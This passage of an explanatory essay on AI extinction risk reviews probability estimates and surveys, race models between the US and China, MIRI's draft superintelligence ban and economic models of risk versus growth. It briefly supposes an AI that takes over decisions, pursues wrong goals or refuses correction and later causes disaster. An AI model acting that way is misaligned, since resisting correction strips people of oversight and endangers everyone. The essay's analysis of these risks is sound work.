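The pessimist's figure for each route is only nine times the strong optimist's, but the resulting probability of doom is 6,561 times as high. The method therefore can't settle how likely doom is. The paper uses it only to argue that the probability is at least 5%. Someone who gives an 80% chance that a barrier or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI must also be more than 75% confident that humanity would survive such AI to keep the probability of doom below 5%. This is a fair challenge to people who call the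 risk negligible, though some of them will accept both numbers.

Multiplying the routes' chances of failure gives the wrong answer unless each figure is the chance of failure given that all the earlier routes have failed. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless, and each of the four routes has a 10% chance of failing in a careful world and a 90% chance in a reckless one. Each route then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying those figures gives 6.25%, but the chance that all four fail is about 33%. The first failure is evidence that the world is reckless, which raises the second route's chance of failing to 82%. The real routes are probably linked in a similar way, since a race fierce enough to prevent a ban would also leave companies less time to work on alignment and monitoring.

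Long chains can also push an estimate down. Yudkowsky describes a multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives none of them a probability close to 100%, and ends up with a tiny number. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination. Similarly, adding two more routes to the moderate optimist's list, each with a 50% chance of failing, would cut the estimate of doom from 6.25% to 1.6% without any new evidence about AI. When survival is the event divided into many stages, as in the calculation about lasting 3,000 years, the same bias raises the estimate of doom.

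The list of routes may also be too short. Cappelen and colleagues mention several unusual possibilities, including a stable conflict between hostile AIs that leaves none of them able to destroy humanity, and people merging with their machines. A fifth route with a 20% chance of success would lower the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to 5%. There may well be routes nobody has thought of, just as many feared disasters have failed to happen for reasons nobody listed beforehand. This possibility is a good reason to distrust very high estimates, but it does little to justify an estimate near zero.

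### What researchers and forecasters answered

Surveys ask people directly for the final probability. The best known is a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of extinction in such surveys are often about 5%, and that between 38% and 51.4% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

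The share varies because AI Impacts worded the question in several ways. The median answer was 5% when it asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 10% when it asked other researchers about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The second outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Researchers probably gave it a higher estimate because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

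More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which today would mean more than 830 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' answers with no scenario specified, and the median forecast of four frontier AI models from September:

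| Who answered, and on what assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Experts thus put the risk by 2050 or 2100 five times as high if progress is rapid. The panel has underestimated how fast AI would progress, which is some reason to lean towards the rapid column. In a survey that began in April 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

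The AI models' forecasts deserve some weight, since in July one model matched the superforecasters on the institute's test. But that test uses questions whose outcomes can be checked, and nobody has a track record of forecasting catastrophes of this size. The four models' forecasts for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

### How the outcome and the panel change the number

The institute's question counts deaths, so it leaves out a disaster in which machines take permanent control but keep everyone alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats survival, the capacities of civilisation and meaningful human agency as separate matters that need not share a scale, so a death toll can't measure all three. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is five times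 the expert panel's figure for the same period, probably in part because it includes disempowerment.

Even careful forecasters can confuse extinction with other outcomes. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's 25% as his probability of human extinction, but his own wording was broader.

Estimates are much higher when catastrophe is defined more broadly. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They gave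 dangerous capabilities the highest probability, 21.5%, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. When the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

Different definitions explain part of the gap between 21.5% and the other panel's 0.3% for 2030, but probably not all of it. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its experts about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They gave this no more than a one-in-four chance by 2031. That is hard to reconcile with a 21.5% chance that a single risk will cause a catastrophe by 2030, unless intangible harms account for much of the MIT figure. The MIT researchers also reported means, which a few very high answers can raise,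 while the institute reported medians.

The choice of experts also affects the estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament of specialists and superforecasters. The AI specialists gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave about 2%. But 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts on the 2026 panel gave 5%, even though AI had become much more capable in the intervening four years. The drop from 12% is more likely to reflect a different choice of experts than good news about AI.

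Members of the public are even more sensitive to how a question is worded. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another, about 750,000 times lower. Most people have no settled number in mind for such an event, so the wording influences their answer. Experts can also misread questions. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report on the panel's first survey after readers found a mistake about a question that had asked people to predict the panel's own later judgement.

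Some critics would discard these probabilities altogether. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford jokes that people who can't keep all the considerations in their heads might as well make up a number and call it P(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) that no validated method supports estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, and that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They still value forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's panel.

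They are right that nobody can check these forecasts against a record of past extinctions. That doesn't mean governments should act as if the probability were zero. Reasonable people can reject that belief too, and acting on it exposes everyone to the risk if it is wrong. Comparisons within a single survey are more useful than its headline figure. The same experts see five times as much danger in rapid progress as in slow progress, which is informative even if both numbers are badly wrong.

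### What the public expects

The American public is less hopeful about AI than experts are. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Among the public, 36.9% thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, and 39% thought it would make them worse. About two-thirds of the public and a similar share of experts expected AI to harm personal relationships.

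The survey on risks suggests that the public is less afraid of AI than experts are. The public gave a 35% probability to the smaller harmful event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median expert gave it 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The public seems to expect smaller effects from AI, both good and bad. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, where credit cards score 7 and electricity 8, the public rated AI's effects by 2040 at 7.25 on average and the experts at 8.06.

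People who doubt that AI will change very much may still want governments to be careful with it. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, though the question did not cover what they would give up in the meantime. In an earlier YouGov poll, from 2023, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. They may not have thought it likely, since even a 1% chance of everyone dying is enough to concern a reasonable person.

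According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the institute's panel has since forecast the benefits too. If progress is rapid, it expects life expectancy to rise by ten years and more than a million fewer people to die of diseases that medicine can't currently eradicate. With rapid progress, the median expert also puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% instead of 2%, so those gains have to be weighed against the extra risk.

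## Whether the race to build superintelligence can be stopped

A ban is the route to survival that depends most directly on governments. The usual objection is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban. A month earlier Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues quote a critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who pointed to Wu's plan and warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

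Companies face the same problem with each other. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to slow down first. OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026. But since 2025 it has said in its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

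Two recent papers use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to work out whether rational countries would keep racing. They reach opposite conclusions.

### A catastrophe that deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first released in December 2025, models a race between two players, such as the United States and China. The first to deploy a very advanced AI takes nearly the whole prize if the AI is safe. If it isn't, both players suffer the same catastrophe. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

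- Deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)*D*

Here *V* is the value of the prize, π is the probability that the AI is safe, *D* is the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe, and *I* is the cost of the investment. Subtracting the second payoff from the first leaves π*V* − *I*. *D* cancels out, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice. Tan calls the cases where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region". These cases become more common as *D* grows, because a bigger catastrophe lowers the expected payoff from deploying but doesn't change how it compares with coming second.

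Suppose the prize is worth 100, the investment costs 10, and there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. One player's expected payoffs are then:

| Cost of a catastrophe | Deploy first | Wait, but the rival deploys | Wait, and the rival waits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | −50 | 0 |
| 5,000 | −420 | −500 | 0 |

If the rival is going to deploy anyway, deploying first is better by 80 in both rows. But in the lower row, both players would be far better off if neither deployed. Tan's result depends on assuming that waiting does nothing to stop the rival. Without that assumption, the size of the catastrophe matters again. In the lower row, waiting is better if there is more than a 16% chance that the rival will wait too. If the loss from a catastrophe were 50,000, that threshold would be 1.6%.

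Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons illustrates the same point. A country that refrains from a first strike can normally expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more cautious. Tan also discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries decide before the race begins whether to cooperate. In that model, cooperation can last if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan's assumption seems reasonable for the last days of a race, when a rival is about to deploy. It is less convincing in December 2026, when nobody has a superintelligence to deploy and each side still has time to influence the other.

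Players who trust themselves more than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. If a player in the lower row thinks its own AI has only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 10% for its rival's, the advantage of deploying first rises from 80 to 335. In this case, a bigger potential catastrophe speeds up the race. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, though at most one of them can be right that his own company is the safest.

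Tan doubts that a limited disaster would stop the race, because it would only raise the players' estimates of *D*. Cappelen and colleagues, by contrast, consider an accident one of the more likely ways to get a ban. Tan accepts that a disaster could help if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could make developers post a large deposit and lose it if they deploy an AI without a safety certificate. They could also make the winner share the prize. In the example above, nobody would rush to deploy if the loser were sure of getting more than 44% of it. But Tan assumes that the winner would dominate the loser completely, and it is hard to see who would then force the winner to share.

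### When a pause serves a country's own interest

In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues published a model in which pausing reduces the danger. Two countries each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause to work on safety. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses develops superintelligence more slowly, but if it wins, it wins safely. A safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and both countries lose *C* in a catastrophe.

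If the countries are equally capable and both pause, each has an even chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 0.5. In one of the paper's main settings, a country that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to about 82%, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), where *C* is how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe win is. That comes to 0.57 if *C* is 1 and 0.45 if *C* is 2. A country therefore gains by breaking the pause only if *C* is below about 1.6.

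When *C* is above 1.6, neither country gains by breaking a pause that both are keeping. But until *C* reaches about 8.9, a country still does best to race if its rival is racing, so a race can continue even though both would prefer a pause. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this kind of situation a trust dilemma. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) points out that restraint is then rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by racing whatever the other does.

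A pause is easier to keep when the gap between winning and losing is smaller. If the loser of the race still gets 0.3, the first threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8. A pause is harder to keep when one country is far ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. With *C* at 2, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does, but the rival will race unless *C* is at least 3.6, because cheating is its only good chance of winning. Restricting China's supply of chips could therefore make China less willing to stop. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) similarly expect China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

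The results also depend on how likely governments think a catastrophe is. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% on surveys of researchers, and many politicians would choose a much lower figure. If a government put the risk at 1% and expected the same head start from racing, it would keep to a mutual pause only if *C* were at least 38. This dependence on governments' beliefs makes it difficult to test the two models against events. Tan sees the acceleration of 2024 and 2025, when experts were already warning of catastrophe, as consistent with the suicide region, but governments that did not believe the experts would also have accelerated.

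Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the Future of Life Institute, think governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cite the 28 countries that signed a declaration about catastrophic AI risks at a British summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since. But signing a declaration is much easier than giving up a lead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Donald Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins". A president who believes the winner gets everything has the least reason to agree to a pause.

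### MIRI's draft agreement

If the race is a trust dilemma, an agreement that lets each side check on the other could end it. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a detailed draft of one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

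The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times the permitted maximum by 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

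To enforce these limits, the coalition would track AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach the level that requires monitoring and two years to reach the banned level. Governments would search for hidden chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. New chips would be easier to track, since NVIDIA designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

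Controlling chips would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a model that needs 100 times the permitted amount today would fit under the limit in a little over four years. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI. Governments would check on the few thousand or tens of thousands of people able to do such research, partly by interviewing them.

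A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would first face sanctions. As a last resort, members could carry out cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. MIRI argues that the agreement could work even if some countries didn't join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud computing could hold back the rest.

### Where critics expect it to fail

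Superintelligence might need far less computing than expected. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its limits thought 10²⁰ operations might be enough. A single H100 can do that many in about a day, and no government could police computing on that scale. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a new approach needing few chips would undermine the agreement.

Another problem is that inspectors would learn too much. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, notes that a data centre is easy to see but can serve many purposes, including commercial products, permitted research and military programmes. To check for a banned training run, inspectors might need to know how many chips the centre has, how they are connected and what they are running. That information would also show a rival how quickly the inspected country could mobilise its computing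 power and how its best laboratory works. Better AI makes this worse, because it lets each side infer more from the same records.

NIPP, an American defence-policy institute, objects that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. This is a good argument against trying to limit all military uses of AI, but a weaker one against MIRI's draft, which mostly counts chips.

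The draft agreement's governance may be a bigger weakness. A council made up at first of only the United States and China would have to approve short-notice inspections unanimously, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, but the agreement is supposed to provide more assurance than those already do.

The draft would also give governments new powers to watch researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but think it would be more dangerous for a handful of people to control a superintelligence. They also concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist, so they propose starting with smaller steps, such as secure communication between officials. The two governments have since made a modest start. After a summit in late September 2026, they agreed to set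 up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

### Lessons from earlier bans

Countries have sometimes given up a weapon. CNAS (2022), an American think tank, says the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has worked remarkably well. But armies have plenty of other ways to disable an enemy, so they lost little by agreeing to it. According to CNAS, attempts to restrict submarine attacks and the bombing of cities did not produce lasting restraint in war. Governments presumably thought these methods would help them win. Many politicians expect superintelligence to be more decisive than either, so these failures are a closer parallel than the laser ban.

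The history of nuclear weapons is more encouraging, because governments accepted some limits on a weapon they valued highly. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to allow three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. The talks failed, according to Daley, partly because inspections were also opportunities for spying. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance.

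The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has had mixed results. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that there were five recognised nuclear powers when it was ratified and that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since. Scher and colleagues reply that more countries would probably have acquired them without the treaty. Four new nuclear powers in half a century is a fairly good record, but a similar record would not be good enough for superintelligence if MIRI is right that a single one, built anywhere, would kill everyone. A ban that eventually failed could still give researchers decades to work on alignment.

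A ban is hard to enforce when the forbidden work is cheap and easy to hide, as it is with biological weapons. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and the treaty banning biological weapons still has no permanent inspection system. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly ran a large weapons programme for years.

Training a frontier model is much easier to detect than making germs because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). This seriously weakens the claim that someone will build superintelligence anyway, since very few could do so unnoticed today. The claim will strengthen if the computing needed keeps falling by two-thirds every year. A lasting ban would have to stop the research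 that reduces the computing needed, which is much harder to detect than a data centre because a few people can do it.

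## Charles Jones's model of economic growth against extinction risk

A successful ban on superintelligence would remove the danger, but also any benefits a safe superintelligence could provide. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk those benefits could justify. He sets aside whether anyone could stop AI and imagines a social planner, a single decision-maker who adds up everyone's welfare and chooses for the whole world.

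### How long to keep the AI running

In Jones's first model, the planner can switch on an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate. Each year of use also carries a small chance of killing everyone. The planner decides how many years, *T*, to use the AI before switching it off for good. By then:

- Consumption per person is *c* = *c*₀ × e^(*gT*), where *c*₀ is consumption today and *g* is the growth rate.
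- The probability that humanity has survived is *S* = e^(−δ*T*), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction.

Expected welfare is *S* × *u*(*c*), the chance of survival multiplied by the value of living at the new level of consumption. Death counts as zero. Another year of AI makes people richer by *g*, but it puts the whole value of their lives at risk with probability δ. The planner should therefore stop when

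*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American today. He starts from a value of a statistical life of $10 million, which works out at $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, and compares that with consumption of about $40,000 a year.

If the yearly risk is 1%, *g*/δ is 10, so the planner keeps the AI running until a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than 5 years' consumption, so the planner never switches the AI on.

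How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on the utility function, which gives the value of living at each level of consumption:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or *ū* + ln *c* if γ = 1

The number γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and Jones chooses the constant *ū* so that *v* is 6 today. The case of γ = 2 is easy to work by hand. With today's consumption as 1, *u* = 7 − 1/*c* and *v* = 7*c* − 1. This equals 10 when *c* is 11/7, or 1.57. At 10% growth, consumption takes 4.5 years to rise that far, and 4.5 years at a 1% yearly risk add up to a total risk of about 4%. Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1% are:

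| γ | Consumption multiplies by | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

### Why extra income justifies so little risk

The planner's caution comes from diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each additional dollar improves a person's life less than the one before. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of life, without limit. When γ is 2, the value of life is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold, and it never reaches 7. Even unlimited wealth would add only a sixth to the value of life. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the planner should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get unlimited wealth, because a 6/7 chance of a life valued at 7 is worth 6, the same as life today.

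Most estimates of γ from people's behaviour are above 1. Jones also finds a γ of 1 or less unappealing because it implies that a planner should accept any extinction risk below 100% in exchange for infinite consumption.

People with different incomes should make different choices even if they have the same γ. The average American should refuse a yearly risk of 2%. But if γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption, and should use the AI for more than five years, at a total risk of 10%. Jones makes the same point about poor countries in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, and adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Their tolerance matters more in practice because they build it.

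### When AI also lengthens lives

An AI able to produce 10% growth might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones's second model allows for this. The planner either adopts the AI for good or never does, and adopting it carries a one-off extinction risk, *d*. The planner should adopt it if

(1 − *d*) × *U*(with AI) > *U*(without AI)

where *U* is the total value of the future. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − *U*(without AI)/*U*(with AI). When γ is 2 and the planner discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births,

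*U* = 7/(0.01 + *m*) − 1/(0.01 + *m* + *g*)

Here *m* is the share of people who die each year. The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone were infinitely rich, and the second subtracts the value lost because they are not. Jones assumes that without AI, growth is 2% and the death rate is 1%, so life expectancy is 100 years. *U* is then 350 − 25 = 325. With 10% growth and the same death rate, *U* is 341.7, so the break-even risk is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy rises to 200 years, *U* to 458 and the break-even risk to 29%.

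| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a cautious planner, halving the death rate matters far more than raising growth from 10% to infinity. Halving the death rate would justify a 26% extinction risk when γ is 2, even if growth stayed at 2%. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Apart from discounting, a second century of life is worth about as much as the first, whereas a second television is worth less than the first.

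A life expectancy of 200 is a lot to assume. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected rapid AI progress to add ten years to life expectancy. In Jones's model, an increase from 100 to 110 years raises the break-even risk from 4.9% to about 9%, a much smaller change than an increase to 200 produces. Nick Bostrom, whose model also depends on life expectancy, considers far longer lives.

### Whether future generations count

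Some critics object that calculations like these leave out future generations. Whether *The AI Dilemma* does so depends on how one reads its 1% discount, because births enter the formula only by offsetting the discount rate. The table is the same whether the planner counts everyone, with a birth rate of 1% and a discount rate of 2%, or counts only people alive today and discounts their future by 1%.

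Giving more weight to the distant future lowers the break-even risk if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but can raise it if AI lengthens lives. Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points in the case of infinite consumption. With γ at 2, the break-even risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the break-even risk instead rises from 30% to 91%, because fewer deaths with the same birth rate make the population grow faster for ever, and the planner counts all the additional people. Jones shows that the result does not depend entirely on endless population growth, since doubling life expectancy would still justify a risk of up to 50% if the number of births per year were fixed and the future undiscounted.

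A blog post, *Modifying Jones' “AI Dilemma” Model*, objects that a planner who values population growth this way could justify almost any gamble, and that repeating such gambles would eventually lead to ruin. By this method, the break-even risk would be 52% if AI doubled population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The post then applies diminishing returns to the number of people as well as to their consumption, which lowers the break-even risk to 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly the returns diminish. The 8% figure is close to Jones's 7.1% for infinite consumption without longer lives, because additional people count for almost nothing when returns diminish that quickly.

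Jones acknowledges another reason for caution. His planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk is the same. Many people think the first is worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild.

### How much to spend on safety

The planner in *The AI Dilemma* can only take the risk or refuse it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). Spread over ten years, that $100,000 is about 12% of output per person each year.

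Jones compares this with Covid, which had a death rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's GDP by limiting their activity. At the same rate, a 1% risk would justify giving up 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade. Jones admits that the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and 4% was not necessarily the right amount. Money for AI safety is also harder to raise because it protects everyone, including those who pay nothing, whereas people who stayed at home during the pandemic were also protecting themselves.

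The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely, so the right amount to spend depends on how much of the risk the money removes. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran ten million simulations with other assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or the spending did too little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he recommended at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

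The spending percentages in Jones's March 2025 draft look too high for its assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to count ten years of reduced consumption as one. With that corrected, the baseline would not justify any spending, since the first $1,000 would buy only about $400 worth of safety.

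Spending on safety is worthwhile under less pessimistic assumptions. If the risk were 5%, the lower of the median answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the first $1,000 would buy about $2,000 worth of safety. The baseline also assumes that lowering the risk by a quarter of a percentage point costs a full year's GDP, roughly $30 trillion. If 1% of that were enough, each American would pay $850 for safety worth $25,000. The first projects are probably much cheaper than the baseline assumes, because so little money has gone into AI safety.

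However, Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety would halve the risk every 2.9 months. If the research were less than 57% as productive as that, no policy could keep the monthly risk below the scenario's limit without delaying AI by more than a year.

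Jones's baseline for spending, unlike *The AI Dilemma*, explicitly gives future generations no value. When he counts one future generation as large as today's, the recommended spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The objection that he leaves out future people therefore strengthens his argument for spending. Including them would also roughly triple the value of safety in the corrected sum, so the first $1,000 would buy about $1,200 worth of safety.

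### A planner who may refuse the technology

Jones assumes that extinction happens either when AI arrives or never. Growiec and Prettner (2026) also consider later disasters in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025. They compare a world that grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over the main decisions and growth reaches up to 40%. The AI might have the wrong goals from the start, or it might begin with good goals but refuse correction when circumstances change, and cause a disaster decades later.

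Their preferred planner has a γ of 1.5 and discounts the future by 3% a year. If AI raised growth to 30%, this planner would accept:

- an immediate extinction risk of up to 0.28%;
- certain extinction, if it came at least 196 years after the takeover;
- a yearly risk that kept rising as people grew richer: never.

The planner refuses the technology unless developers can bring the risk very close to zero. But if γ is 1, the same planner would accept an immediate risk of 45%.

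The figure of 0.28% is far stricter than any in Jones's tables, mainly because Growiec and Prettner value life more highly. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be better than death. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. If it were worth 6, their planner would accept a risk of about 16%. Jones's value is better supported because he bases it on what people pay to avoid small risks, though such evidence may be a poor guide to extinction.

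Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk. Even with γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, people would return to today's consumption in about seven years, so the sacrifice is less drastic than it sounds. But this depends on that growth occurring and on the money removing the whole risk.

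In an earlier paper, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner explain why people might spend too little on safety even if they believe in the danger. They argue that extinction risk makes people impatient, since there is less reason to save for a future that may never come. The risk of one's own death has a weaker effect on people who care about their children, because the children can still enjoy what their parents leave. If humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction every year, its expected future is about 100 years, and cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point adds 11 years. If the yearly risk is 10%, the expected future is about ten years, and the same cut adds only about five weeks.

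This paradox applies to a risk that recurs every year. If AI poses a one-time risk, a higher risk makes safety more valuable, and in Jones's spending model doubling the risk raises the best level of spending. The paradox also weakens if research reduces a yearly risk by a proportion instead of a fixed amount. Halving the yearly risk doubles the expected length of humanity's future, whether the risk starts at 1% or 10%.

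### Who decides, and on what figures

No social planner exists, and in Tan's model rivals race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms dividing their resources between speed and safety do the same if the market is large enough. Jones's break-even risk can therefore show that a race is a mistake without giving any racer a reason to stop. Jones told Gilson that AI companies are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, and he has suggested taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

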